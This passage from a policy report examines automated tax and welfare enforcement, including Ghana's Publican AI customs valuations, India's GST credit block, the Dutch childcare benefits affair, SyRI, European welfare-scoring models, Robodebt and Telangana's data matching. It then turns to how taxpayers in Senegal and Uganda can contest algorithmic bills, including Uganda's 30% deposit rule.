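| Revenue authority, for July | About 4 billion cedis | 6.1 billion cedis | About 53% |
| Revenue authority, September | $350 million | Over $450 million | Over 28% |

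These claims can't all describe the same increase. Sarpong put the gain between April and June at 1.3 to 1.5 billion cedis a month and said the finance minister had told Parliament the same. If that gain were a 17% rise, customs would have been collecting about 8 billion a month beforehand, more than it collected even in July. The minister may have used a different baseline or a different definition of customs revenue.

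The deputy finance minister described the $3 million a day claimed earlier for the February pilot as money the state would otherwise have lost. But customs already used reference prices to question low declarations, so officers would probably have raised some of the declared prices anyway.

The cedi's depreciation explains part of the rise in revenue. The currency lost 7.9% of its value against the dollar between January and June 2026, according to EY's *2026 Mid-Year Budget Review Insights* (2026). An import with an unchanged dollar price therefore costs about 8.6% more in cedis, and the duty on it rises by the same proportion. That alone would lift monthly revenue from 4 billion cedis to about 4.34 billion. If import volume had also grown by a hypothetical 10%, revenue would reach 4.78 billion, and just over half of the rise to June's 5.5 billion would be unrelated to the software.

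The increase in dollar revenue is harder to dismiss because a weaker cedi doesn't explain it, though more imports, higher world prices or a shift towards goods with higher duties could.

In July 2025 Ghana's government announced that, besides adopting AI, it would introduce advance cargo information and restructure the customs division, according to GhanaWeb (2025). In March 2026 officers lost the power to set values below the system's, and a committee took over disputes. A ban on low valuations might have raised revenue even if the minimum prices had come from a printed list.

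Import duties, however, fell 8.3% short of their target in the first half of 2026, according to the *2026 Q2 Fiscal Newsletter* (2026) from Ghana's Ministry of Finance. In late November customs still had a "revenue gap" of 14.35 billion cedis to close by the end of the year, according to allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026). At July's rate, customs would need more than two months to collect that much. Neither figure rules out a gain, because the government may have set its targets expecting the software to raise revenue. Before the launch, officials had forecast a rise of 40% to 45%.

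A better test is possible because vehicle imports were still outside the system in April. Economists could compare the tax collected per dollar of imports before and after March, for vehicles and for other goods. If it rose only for the other goods, exchange rates and general growth would probably not explain the rise. To separate the effect of the software from that of the ban on lower values, the authority could randomly choose some cases in which officers see the system's figure but are not bound by it.

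The reform package probably raised revenue, since revenue rose sharply when it was introduced and it gave officers a strong reason to value goods higher. But the $100 million is the difference between two periods, not an estimate of the software's effect. It also includes any money importers paid because the system overvalued their goods. Better detection and overcharging both raise revenue, so to tell them apart, the authority would need to publish how many flagged importers appealed and how many won.

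### Bills for every mismatched invoice

Publican AI compares the value of a shipment with what other people paid for similar goods. Invoice matching seems much safer because it compares the seller's and the buyer's VAT reports of the same sale.

Almunia, Hjort and colleagues found in *Strategic or confused firms?* (2024) that the two reports disagreed in 79% of monthly records in Uganda. At that rate, an authority that billed every mismatch among 1,000 pairs of trading firms would send 790 bills a month, or 9,480 a year. If each reply took an hour to check, the work would occupy six officials full time.

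Many of those bills could be for tax nobody evaded. Suppose the VAT rate is 18%, and a seller issues an invoice for 100 on 30 March that the buyer enters in April.

| Month | Seller reports | Buyer reports | Apparent problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 100 | 0 | Sale without a purchase |
| April | 0 | 100 | Purchase without a sale |

The seller has paid 18 in tax and the buyer has deducted 18, so the state has lost nothing. But the April records look exactly like those of a fake purchase. Software that checked each month separately would bill the buyer 18, even though the seller had already paid the tax on that invoice.

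Even when tax has been lost, a mismatch between two firms' records doesn't show which firm owes it. If the buyer claims purchases of 100 and the seller reports sales of 60, either one may be lying, or a clerk may have typed the wrong number. Billing the buyer can punish an honest firm for its supplier's fraud, and billing the seller lets a buyer create a debt for another firm by inventing an invoice. Billing both would collect the tax twice. Australia's Robodebt scheme did great harm through a similar shortcut, treating differences between income records as welfare debts.

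An authority could reduce false alarms by ignoring small differences, comparing totals over several months, and pursuing only cases in which the buyer's figure is higher than the seller's. It could then ask both firms for the invoice before issuing a bill. *Enhancing Revenue Collection Capacity through Automation* (Gupta, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) reports, in its review of earlier studies, that notices to the customers of known fake firms in Ecuador raised those customers' tax payments by 13.7%. But the Ecuadorian authority had first identified the fake firms through an intensive and costly investigation.

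### India's block on firms that do not pay

India automated a much simpler check. Under its goods and services tax, a form of VAT, a firm files two returns. The first lists each sales invoice and creates the credits that the firm's customers deduct from their own tax. The second reports total sales and purchases, and the firm can't file it without paying the tax due. A firm could therefore file the first return, skip the second, and give its customers credits for tax it had never paid.

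Since August 2021, the national filing portal has blocked the credit return of any firm whose payment returns for the previous two months are outstanding. No official has to approve the block. The software checks whether a return has arrived, which the authority already knows, and doesn't estimate anyone's income. A firm that forgot to file can lift the block by filing and paying.

Gupta and colleagues studied the effect in Delhi. They classified firms as probable issuers of fake credits in the first half of 2021, mostly because the firms' credit returns showed at least 10% more sales than their payment returns. They compared these suspects with similar firms before and after the change. The table shows the change in the share of suspects filing each return, relative to the comparison firms.

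| Monthly filing | All suspected firms | Suspected firms that had skipped a payment return |
|---|---|---|
| Credit return | −2.9 points | −10.9 points |
| Payment return | −0.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Neither return | +1.5 points | +9.7 points |

Behavior changed most after the block among firms that had skipped payments before, as one would expect if the block was the cause. These firms didn't respond by paying, and many stopped filing altogether, which usually leads the authority to cancel a firm's registration.

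The suspects' customers paid about 5% more tax, after credits, over the following eight months. They didn't replace the lost credits with purchases from other suppliers, and their sales showed no clear decline. A factory that lost a real supplier would have needed another or produced less, so many of the purchases probably never took place. Gupta and colleagues estimate the gain in Delhi at 1.6 to 5.4 billion rupees a year (about $22 million to $73 million), or roughly 1.5% to 4.5% of suspected fake credits.

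This is a small share of the fraud, but it cost the authority almost nothing. The block also stops the credit before a customer can use it, so the authority does not have to recover the money later. The difficulty of recovering money may explain the disappointing results of the inspection trial in an Indian state.

The evidence is weaker on honest firms in trouble. A small manufacturer whose biggest client pays late may be unable to pay its own VAT for two months. Once the portal blocks its credit return, its other clients can't deduct the VAT they paid it, so they may buy elsewhere. Losing those sales would leave the manufacturer with even less money to pay the overdue tax and lift the block. The clients suffer too, because they have already paid VAT to a supplier that didn't pass it on to the government.

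Gupta and colleagues found almost no effect on firms whose earlier discrepancies were negligible, which suggests that such cases were rare. But their main sample leaves out firms that file quarterly, an option for those with taxable revenue below 15 million rupees (about $200,000) a year. The researchers analysed these firms separately and found that they added little to revenue, but a block can still cause such a firm to close. An authority copying the rule could warn firms before blocking them and let those that admit what they owe pay in instalments.

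### South Africa's automatic assessments

South Africa's revenue service automatically assesses more than six million taxpayers, far more than any system described so far. Unlike those systems, it calculates each person's tax from what employers, banks, medical schemes and retirement funds report. Taxpayers who agree with the result don't need to file a return, and those who disagree can file one to correct it.

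Taxpayers who don't respond are still treated as agreeing, as with a Senegalese tax notice, but this is less dangerous here. An employer has usually deducted tax from the salary during the year, so the final calculation mostly settles a small difference. Taxpayers can also compare the figures with a payslip or a bank certificate. By contrast, a Ghanaian importer who receives a higher valuation has to dispute a range of prices drawn from other people's transactions.

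An automatic assessment can still be wrong if, for example, a medical scheme misreports a member's contributions, and a member who doesn't check it may pay too much. Automatic assessment also does little to catch people with income that no third party reports, because they may be happy to accept an assessment that leaves it out.

A low-capacity authority could copy the method for civil servants and employees of large companies, whose employers already report their pay. But it has no independent record of the income of a market trader who buys and sells in cash, so it would have to base an automatic bill on what similar traders seem to earn.

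## What went wrong with welfare-fraud algorithms in Europe and Australia

Welfare agencies in rich countries were scoring claimants and raising debts automatically before most poorer states tried anything similar for taxes. Courts, auditors and journalists have since examined the results. The Dutch childcare benefits affair is especially relevant because a tax administration ran the scheme.

### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

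Dutch parents who work or study can claim back part of the cost of registered daycare. The share ranges from 33.3% for high-income families to 96% for low-income families, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax administration pays in advance and works out the exact entitlement later, so many honest parents have to repay some of the money.

From 2013, a risk model scored applications and renewals. Its developers had compared past applications that officials considered correct with ones they considered incorrect. The model scored each application on several dozen risk factors, with higher scores for those that more closely resembled the incorrect ones. The administration approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official, who could label the parent a fraudster but had no information on why the application had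 scored so high.

One risk factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government told Amnesty International that considering citizenship did not make nationality a risk factor. Amnesty rejected this, and the government's claim seems wrong, since two applications that differed only in whether the applicant was Dutch would get different scores.

The size of the debt came from a strict reading of the law, not from the score, which did not create a debt on its own. Under that reading, a small error could cost a family its whole benefit. Suppose daycare costs a low-income family €12,000 a year, of which the state pays €11,520 and the parents owe €480. If the parents paid only €400, the administration could reclaim the entire €11,520. A missing signature on the daycare contract could have the same result. A high-income family with the same fees would have received €3,996, so the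 same mistake would have cost it about a third as much.

| Stage | What determined the outcome |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to investigate | The model's score, or an official's own search |
| Stopping payments during the check | Administrative practice |
| Labelling a parent a fraudster | An official's decision |
| Setting the amount to repay | A strict reading of the law |
| Refusing repayment by instalments | A fixed threshold, such as a debt above €3,000 |

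Families would still have faced ruin over small errors if the administration had picked the same number of parents at random. Even with the model in use, the family above would have lost €80 if the administration had reclaimed only what parents owed. The model's main effect was to direct this treatment disproportionately at people without Dutch citizenship.

Officials also discriminated without using the algorithm. After a fraud alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality, they investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. They also had a financial reason to be harsh, because the administration expected fraud detection to recover enough money to cover its own costs.

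### Why nobody corrected it sooner

Parents who asked which document was missing often got no answer. Four advisory bodies warned in 2016 and 2017 that the benefits system could quickly push people into serious debt, and in August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families. The Council of State, the highest administrative court for such cases, accepted the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who appealed and got a hearing before independent judges could still owe the full amount.

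OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?* recounts that many families fell into poverty, couples separated and some people died by suicide. Before resigning in January 2021, the Dutch cabinet admitted that the tax administration was more likely to investigate parents with foreign or dual nationality.

The administration also kept a fraud blacklist, FSV, which held 270,000 people's names, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022). People on it faced intense supervision, often because of information that was inaccurate, outdated or unrelated to fraud, according to JURIST's *Netherlands data protection watchdog finds tax authority violated GDPR* (2021).

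The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €3.7 million for its fraud blacklist. The total included €1 million for having no legal basis, €750,000 for incorrect and obsolete data, and €450,000 for waiting more than a year to ask the administration's own privacy officer about the risks, according to EDPB's *Tax Administration fined for fraud ‘black list’* (2022). The authority had earlier fined the administration €2.75 million for processing childcare applicants' dual nationality, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*, and neither fine compensated the people affected.

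### Compensation up to 2026

More than 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and the government had assessed all of them by the end of 2025, according to a letter published by the Dutch parliament (Staten-Generaal). Recognised victims get at least €30,000, and the average payment after assessment was €40,400. *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2024) reported that the government had recognised 37,700 victims by August 2024, with assessments still under way.

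The government expects the operation to cost no more than €11.6 billion in total, according to answers to parliament on berthub.eu. That is about €168,000 per applicant, far more than the average payment, because the operation also deals with debts, further damages, support for families and schemes for children and former partners. By comparison, the state estimated welfare fraud at between €0.5 billion and €1 billion in a 2020 court case.

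Many parents are still waiting for compensation for further losses, such as a lost home or income. More than 20,000 had applied by June 2026, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026). The original damages committee would have needed at least another ten to twenty years, so the government moved the parents waiting for it to faster procedures. Hart van Nederland reported in *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) that one of these procedures was handling about 300 claims a month in September and needed to reach 675 to meet the government's target of making every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent, according to van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's questions to the government, *Een uitspraak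 van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026).

In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 parents had wrongly received compensation. The state secretary called the report incorrect and incomplete, and refused to reopen their cases. Part of the dispute concerns parents who lost their benefits for supposedly not answering letters. The surviving postal records show that the administration sent a standard letter, but not whether or how a parent replied. Without a record of replies, the state could not justify many of the original decisions or easily tell which parents they had wronged. A tax authority that treats silence as agreement could face the same problem.

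### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch government had another fraud detection system, Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI), which linked data from several public bodies. Municipalities, the tax administration and others could ask the social affairs minister to run it on a chosen area. Software replaced names with codes and awarded points for signs of fraud, with rarer signs scoring higher. Analysts reviewed cases above a cut-off, and the minister could then issue a risk report. The requesting bodies could use the report for two years. The law did not require anyone to tell the person concerned.

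Civil society groups sued the state and won in February 2020. The judgment, The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), rests on Article 8 of the convention, which protects private life. A state may interfere with private life to protect the country's economic well-being, but the interference must be necessary and strike a fair balance.

The court accepted that fighting fraud was an important enough aim, and it did not require the state to prove in advance that SyRI worked. It ruled against the law because the safeguards were too weak. The indicators, the model and the data used in each project were secret, so people could hardly defend themselves against a risk report. Judges also could not check how the state had validated the model.

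Secrecy also made it impossible to assess the risk of discrimination. The state had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court saw a danger that the software would make links based on low income or an immigrant background, but it did not find that SyRI had discriminated. The court's other main objection was that the law allowed the use of almost any kind of personal data, and no independent body checked beforehand whether a project needed all of it.

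The court therefore ruled that Section 65 of the relevant act and Chapter 5a of its decree had no binding effect for the claimants and the people they represented. It left in place Section 64, the general power to exchange data. It also refused to order the state to publish the risk models or destroy all the data it had collected.

The ruling leaves room for tax authorities to use risk scores. The court distinguished SyRI from earlier cases in which agencies had compared a limited set of data using objective criteria. It also suggested that other legal safeguards might make up for keeping a model secret. An authority could argue, for instance, that firms would game the model if it were published, and that an independent auditor had examined it. That argument would be much weaker if the auditor reported to the official who ran the system.

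### Scoring models in Rotterdam, France, Sweden and Denmark

Outsiders have examined welfare models in several other places, but what they could measure depended on what they managed to obtain.

| System | What investigators had | What they could test |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | The model and training data | How a change in one trait affected a score |
| France | Source code of older versions | Scores of hypothetical households |
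| Sweden | Results for flagged and randomly chosen people | Who was flagged, rightly or wrongly |
| Denmark | Documents, partly redacted | Which traits the models used |

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank about 30,000 welfare recipients for investigation. The model used 315 variables, including age, sex, language skills and caseworkers' impressions, and was trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. In 2023, the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* analysed the model by changing one trait at a time, and found that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The city had already stopped using the model after its audit office warned of bias. The city said it could not be sure of removing that bias.

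The French family benefits fund, CNAF, scores millions of households every month. The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code for older versions of the scoring system and published it in 2023. The group found that having a low income, being unemployed or receiving a minimum-income benefit raised the score, as did combining a disability benefit with work. CNAF replied that the score only selects cases for checking, that staff make the decisions, and that the aim is to find overpayments, including honest mistakes. In October 2024, fifteen organisations asked France's highest administrative court to stop the scoring.

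In France, CNAF built its formula from checks on randomly chosen households, which largely avoids the problem of selective labels, but the formula still picks out poor people. Someone with irregular work has to report more changes than someone on a steady salary, so they have more chances to make a mistake. Better training data can make such a model more accurate without making the checks any less concentrated on the poor.

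In Sweden, the social insurance agency used a model to select parents who had claimed benefits for staying home with a sick child. It refused to reveal how the model worked, arguing that disclosure would help people cheat. Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* obtained 2017 data from the inspectorate that oversees the agency. They reported in 2024 that the model disproportionately flagged women, people with foreign backgrounds, people on lower incomes and those without a university degree. Because the data also covered randomly chosen claimants, the journalists could examine false positives, and they found that the same groups were more likely to be wrongly flagged. The agency said its system complied with the law.

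Denmark's benefits agency, Udbetaling Danmark, uses up to 60 models to flag possible fraud. One is meant to identify people who claim benefits as single but live with a partner, and another checks for ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. Amnesty described the models in its 2024 study *Coded Injustice*, but the agency refused to provide the data for a full audit. The study makes a good case that the models could discriminate, but without that data it could not measure how often they do. The agency replied that its work was lawful and that a caseworker decides each case.

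### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair model

Amsterdam knew about these failures and tried to avoid them. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed closer investigation. The developers used only 15 variables, left out nationality and sex, and chose a type of model whose workings caseworkers could inspect. They also consulted outside experts and a council of welfare recipients, which opposed the project.

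An early version still wrongly flagged people with a migration background more often than others. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data so that some past cases counted more than others. The correction worked on past cases, and the city began a pilot on real applications in 2023.

In the pilot, the model became biased again, this time wrongly flagging Dutch nationals and women more often. It also did no better than the caseworkers it was supposed to help. The city ended the project that year. *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper *Trouw* reported this in 2025, with extensive access to the model and the people who built it.

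The reversal may have occurred because new applicants differed from those in the training data. It may also have been partly due to chance, since a short pilot produces few wrong flags in each group. Either way, a low-capacity authority should not rely on a single fairness test before launch. Amsterdam could discover the problem because it compared the model with caseworkers, recorded the results by group, and was willing to abandon the project.

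### Robodebt and the averaging of income

Australia's Robodebt scheme matched welfare payments against tax records, much as a tax authority matches returns against third-party data, and its central error was in simple arithmetic.

Australian benefits depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the tax office data gave a total for the year. The scheme divided this total by the number of fortnights, usually 26, and treated the result as the person's income in each one.

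Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, minus 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A casual worker earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other half, and correctly receives $500 a fortnight. Her income for the year is 13 × $2,000 = $26,000, which averages $1,000 a fortnight.

| | In work, 13 fortnights | Out of work, 13 fortnights |
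|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Income after averaging | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit allowed after averaging | Not claimed | $50 |

At $1,000 a fortnight, she would be entitled to $500 − 0.5 × $900 = $50. The software therefore calculates that she was overpaid $450 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for $5,850, although she owes nothing. The two records conflict only because one covers a year and the other a fortnight.

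Officials had long used the tax data as a lead, but they normally asked employers for details before raising a debt. They handled about 20,000 such cases a year. The automated scheme began in 2015, and by late 2016 it was sending up to 20,000 letters a week. Recipients had to explain the discrepancy themselves, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the payslips, the scheme could raise a debt based on the averaged figure.

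Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled in several cases that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so most recipients never heard of them. Averaging ended in November 2019, when the government conceded a test case that Deanna Amato, a recipient, had brought with help from a legal aid organisation.

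By then the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. It refunded what it had collected, paid A$112 million to settle a class action, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel witnesses and documents, condemned the scheme in 2023 as "crude and cruel".

A tax authority would repeat Robodebt's error if it divided a shop's yearly card receipts by 12 and billed the owner for every month in which the shop had declared less, without crediting the other months. A seller of school uniforms would look like a tax evader for most of the year. Like Robodebt, this method would need no machine learning, so a law that regulated only AI might not cover it.

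### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

The Indian state of Telangana used data matching with far fewer staff to check the results. Its system, Samagra Vedika, links records that seem to belong to the same person across government databases. If the records suggest that someone who receives subsidised food owns a car, officials may treat the household as too rich to qualify.

Names are a weak basis for such links because many people share them and clerks spell them differently. In January 2024 Al Jazeera and The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of journalists, reported that the system had confused Syed Ali, a rickshaw puller, with Syed Hyder Ali, who owned a car. Syed Ali's family could not get subsidised food. Software that linked 99% of ten million people correctly would still make 100,000 mistakes.

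Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million food cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected about 142,000 new applications. The Samagra Vedika software did not cause all of these decisions, since the state introduced it partway through the period. In 2022 India's Supreme Court ordered the state to recheck the cancelled cards. By that July, officials had processed 205,734 applications and found 15,471 households eligible, or 7.5%. That figure is not the software's error rate, because officials checked only people who applied again, and many families may not have known they could.

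Unique taxpayer numbers would reduce the risk of such mix-ups in tax, but only in databases that record them reliably.

### Which failures could recur in tax

Governments can shift the burden of proof onto taxpayers at least as easily as onto welfare claimants, as Ghana's use of Publican AI shows. Many tax laws already require taxpayers to keep records and justify their returns, so an automated bill may not look like a change in the rules.

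Secrecy is also a problem in tax enforcement, though tax authorities have a better excuse for it than welfare agencies, because a firm can adjust its return to avoid a flag more easily than a welfare claimant can change her age or the number of her children. That is a reason to conceal the exact weights but not the grounds for a particular bill. A tax authority could tell a taxpayer that customs records showed higher imports than her return without revealing how many points the discrepancy was worth.

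Mass notices could do more damage in a low-capacity state. Australia had fairly reliable addresses, telephone lines and a free tribunal, and people still received letters they could not effectively answer. Where the post is less reliable, more of the people who fail to answer will have owed nothing.

The comparison is weaker in other respects. Many taxpayers are firms, and a company with an accountant can usually survive a wrong bill better than a family can survive losing its income. If the company fails, its owners may keep their homes. Most small traders lack these protections, since they run their businesses in their own names and live on what they earn.

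Tax authorities also have more to gain than welfare agencies from a few large cases. If a system bills 1,000 small traders 50,000 francs each, it brings in at most 50 million. An importer that conceals 500 million francs of profit taxed at 30% owes 150 million, and an inspector can examine that firm individually. Few welfare claimants owe such large sums, so welfare agencies have more reason to pursue small debts automatically.

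### Who exposed the failures

Internal controls did not stop the worst of these schemes in time. In the Netherlands, the ombudsman, lawyers, journalists, members of parliament and whistle-blowers kept pressing the government until it gave way. Civil society groups went to court and got SyRI stopped. Robodebt's averaging ended with a legal aid case, and the royal commission later established what officials had known. The Swedish findings depended on data that an inspectorate had collected independently of the agency.

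Some of these institutions exist in poorer states. India's Supreme Court ordered the rechecks in Telangana. In 2021 Kenya's High Court ruled against the rollout of a digital identity card because the government had not first assessed the risks to personal data. Human rights organisations investigated the results of welfare scoring that the World Bank financed in Jordan and Serbia. Ghana has a right to information law, but its revenue authority refused a request for the Publican AI contract.

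Tax cases are harder to expose than welfare cases, even where courts and newspapers are strong. Confidentiality rules keep outsiders from comparing taxpayers' files, and a trader who complains publicly may invite another audit. A wrongly billed importer also attracts less sympathy than a parent who has lost childcare benefits.

Correcting such mistakes also takes money. The Dutch state could budget €11.6 billion for its victims, and Australia could refund the debts it had collected. A government that had already spent the money from wrong tax bills might admit the error and still make taxpayers wait years for a refund.

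## How a taxpayer can contest an algorithmic decision

Journalists and royal commissions investigate very few of tax authorities' mistakes. The person who receives a wrong tax bill usually has to get it corrected, through a procedure that lawmakers designed for mistakes made by human inspectors.

### From the notice to the last court

In Senegal, a taxpayer can first contest the decision by answering the initial notice within 30 days. If the taxpayer and the inspector both use all their allotted time, and the collection order follows at once, payment is due about three and a half months after the notice. A taxpayer who doesn't answer has legally agreed with the findings before any later appeal begins.

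The easiest way for a taxpayer to correct a mistake is to reply to the notice, since the reply can be a one-page letter. But the notice has to be specific enough to answer. One that alleges only "undeclared sales of 40 million francs" gives a trader little to disprove. If it adds that customs recorded a shipment of tiles under her taxpayer number on 12 March, she can show that she sells cloth and that a clerk mistyped a digit. An authority that uses a risk score can still write such a notice. This is harder when a model has estimated her income from what similar traders earn, because there may be no single wrong record to point to.

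If the inspector confirms the bill, the taxpayer can appeal to the Minister of Finance or to a court. The tax administration reports to the minister, as Bachas and colleagues note, so only the court is independent. Taxpayers can't count on either appeal to suspend payment.

Uganda has a specialist Tax Appeals Tribunal between the revenue authority and the courts. A taxpayer first objects to the authority and then has 30 days from its decision to apply to the tribunal. Under the *Tax Appeals Tribunals Act* (1997), three members hear each case, none of whom may be a civil servant or an officer of the authority, and the taxpayer may appear without a lawyer. The taxpayer has to prove that the assessment is excessive, which is difficult for a trader who paid the right tax but kept no books.

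When software produced the bill, taxpayers may also have to choose their grounds for contesting it before they can see what went wrong. They can normally use only the grounds in their original objection, but the authority has until 30 days after receiving the tribunal application to hand over its reasons and documents. Suppose a firm objects that its sales were lower than the bill assumes, and the documents then show that the software merged its records with another firm's. If the tribunal treats this as a new ground, the firm needs permission to raise it. A good adviser would have included "the authority used the wrong data" in the objection, but a shopkeeper without an adviser probably wouldn't think of it.

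Once the duty to disclose applies, the authority must produce every document it holds that is necessary for the review, including documents that rules on privilege or the public interest would otherwise protect. A tribunal could use this duty to demand the records behind an automated tax bill.

Either side can appeal from the tribunal to the High Court and then to the Court of Appeal, but only on questions of law. The tribunal is therefore the only independent body that normally decides whether the data were right.

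Deadlines can also work in the taxpayer's favour. On 30 June 2026 the tribunal ruled for a hotel company after the authority failed to decide its objection within 90 days, according to PwC's *Tax Appeals Tribunal clarifies the 90-Day rule for URA objection decisions* (2026). The company had chosen to treat its objection as allowed, and the tribunal held the authority's later decision void. Unlike under Senegal's rule, the authority's silence can cancel the bill. But the taxpayer has to know about the rule and invoke it, so an authority may miss thousands of deadlines and lose only a few cases.

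### Contesting the audit itself

These procedures let a taxpayer contest her tax bill, but she usually has no comparable procedure for finding out why the authority chose her for an audit or for stopping the audit.

It makes sense that a fault in the risk score is not enough to cancel an audit, because a firm that hid half its sales owes the tax however the authority found it. Otherwise, such a firm could avoid the tax by challenging the score, and every audit could begin with months of argument about statistics.

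An honest firm that is audited and cleared has no tax bill to appeal. Suppose an algorithm selects the same importer three years in a row and inspectors clear it each time. The importer has still had to pay an accountant for each audit. To show that the selection was discriminatory, it would need the audit records of similar firms, which are confidential.

Uganda's act lets the tribunal review "any assessment, determination, decision or notice". A lawyer could argue that this includes a notice of audit. Even if the tribunal agreed, the taxpayer would have to prove that the authority should have decided differently.

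In some countries it is unclear whether a letter generated by software counts as a decision. *Ethics in AI Use for Tax Administration* (Nezhad Nisi, Daly and Dechesne, 2025) discusses the Australian case *Pintarich* (2018). The tax office had sent Pintarich a computer-generated letter naming a lump sum that would settle his debt. He paid it, and the office later demanded more interest. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had made up their mind to reduce the interest. A taxpayer might therefore be unable to hold an authority to what its software wrote. The same reasoning could complicate an appeal against an automated bill, unless the law covers such notices explicitly, as Uganda's does.

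### Uganda's 30% deposit

A pay-first rule requires a taxpayer to pay some or all of a disputed tax before an appeal is heard. In Uganda, the taxpayer must pay 30% of the tax assessed or the undisputed part, whichever is greater. On a bill of 10 million shillings, a taxpayer who agrees they owe 4 million must pay 4 million, while one who agrees they owe only 1 million must pay 3 million, including 2 million that may not be due.

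Since March 2025 the authority has held these deposits separately until the tribunal decides, according to EY's *Uganda Revenue Authority requires new method for prepaying 30% of tax assessed* (2025). Paying the deposit doesn't necessarily protect the rest of the taxpayer's money. In a case that EY (2026) describes, the authority ordered the telecommunications company Ericsson's bank to hand over disputed tax before the deadline for objecting had passed. Ericsson then paid about 3.1 billion shillings as its deposit in 2019, and the bank sent the authority the remaining 7.2 billion.

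Ugandan courts have disagreed about the limits of the deposit rule. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld an equivalent rule in the VAT law in *Uganda Projects Implementation and Management Centre v Uganda Revenue Authority*. The taxpayer, a non-governmental organisation, argued that its community work for a census and a referendum was not taxable. The authority had already taken all the money in the organisation's bank accounts, but still objected that the organisation had not paid the deposit.

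The seven judges accepted that the rule restricted access to justice, but found the restriction justified because citizens have a constitutional duty to pay taxes promptly so that government can keep running. They also reasoned that a taxpayer who couldn't pay could, for example, ask the head of the authority for more time and, if refused, go to the High Court. In practice these options are weak. According to John Jet Tusabe, a tax director at the accounting firm BDO East Africa, permission to pay the deposit in instalments is extremely difficult to get (Businge, *Uganda’s private sector pushes for reform of a disputed tax appeals requirement*). Taxpayers often need a separate case to challenge a refusal.

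In *Fuelex (U) Ltd v Uganda Revenue Authority* (2020), the Constitutional Court of Uganda limited the 30% deposit rule for taxpayers who contest a tax bill. Fuelex, a fuel company, had disputed a bill of 160 million shillings, and the tribunal had referred the constitutional question to the court in 2009, according to New Vision's *30% payment by aggrieved tax payers unconstitutional*. The judges held by four votes to one that the state can't demand the deposit from a taxpayer whose challenge is not about the amount of tax, according to Eagle Online's *Court rules that it is illegal for URA to get 30%* (2020). The deposit still applies to disputes about the amount, although New Vision's headline suggests otherwise.

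A taxpayer who argues that the law doesn't let software issue an assessment is challenging the assessment's legality and may not need to pay first, but one who argues that the software confused two firms is probably disputing the amount and must. Yet mix-ups of this kind are likely to be the more common problem, and a small trader can recognise them. Tusabe says there is still no clear test for separating the two kinds of dispute.

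Two rulings in 2026 eased the rule further. In March the tribunal excused MTN Uganda, a mobile phone company, from the deposit on a bill of 169.9 billion shillings because the authority had not followed due process, according to Charmar News' *Why the Tax Appeals Tribunal has blocked URA from collecting Shs169.9bn* (2026). *No Cash, No Problem* (Turinawe, 2026) describes the other case, in which the authority billed Jaala Higenyi Alfred about $1.1 million in capital gains tax over the sale of a school and seized his armoured vehicle, worth more than $265,000. The tribunal refused to count the vehicle towards the deposit and dismissed his case, but the High Court ruled that the vehicle did count and that the tribunal should have given him time to pay the remaining $77,000 or so.

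Business groups petitioned parliament in April 2026 to abolish or soften the deposit. There is a precedent in the special law for the East African Crude Oil Pipeline, which caps the project's deposit at $1 million and lets a bank guarantee cover the rest. Other taxpayers must generally pay in cash. EY's June 2026 list of the year's main tax amendments includes no changes to the Tax Appeals Tribunals Act.

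Other African states have different rules on paying disputed tax. Kenya asks taxpayers to pay only the part they accept, and its parliament rejected a proposed 20% deposit in 2023, according to the petition as Businge reports it. Tanzania requires a third of the tax but allows a waiver for good reason. In South Africa the tax generally remains payable during a dispute, but a senior official can suspend payment, and an unpaid bill doesn't prevent the taxpayer from being heard.

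Ghana's 2016 Revenue Administration Act sets the deposit for an objection at 30% of the disputed amount for most taxes and 100% for import duties, although the head of the authority can waive or reduce it. An importer who formally objects to a value from Publican AI may therefore have to pay all the extra duty first.

### When an appeal costs more than it saves

Even a taxpayer who will probably win may be better off not appealing. Suppose a taxpayer has a 60% chance of getting the whole bill cancelled, borrows a 30% deposit for two years at 25% simple interest, and pays an adviser a fixed fee of 400,000.

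| | Bill of 10 million | Bill of 500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving | 6,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Interest on the deposit | 1,500,000 | 75,000 |
| Adviser's fee | 400,000 | 400,000 |
| Total cost | 1,900,000 | 475,000 |
| Expected gain or loss | +4,100,000 | −175,000 |

The large taxpayer should appeal and the small one shouldn't, although their cases are equally strong. For a bill of size *B*, the appeal breaks even when

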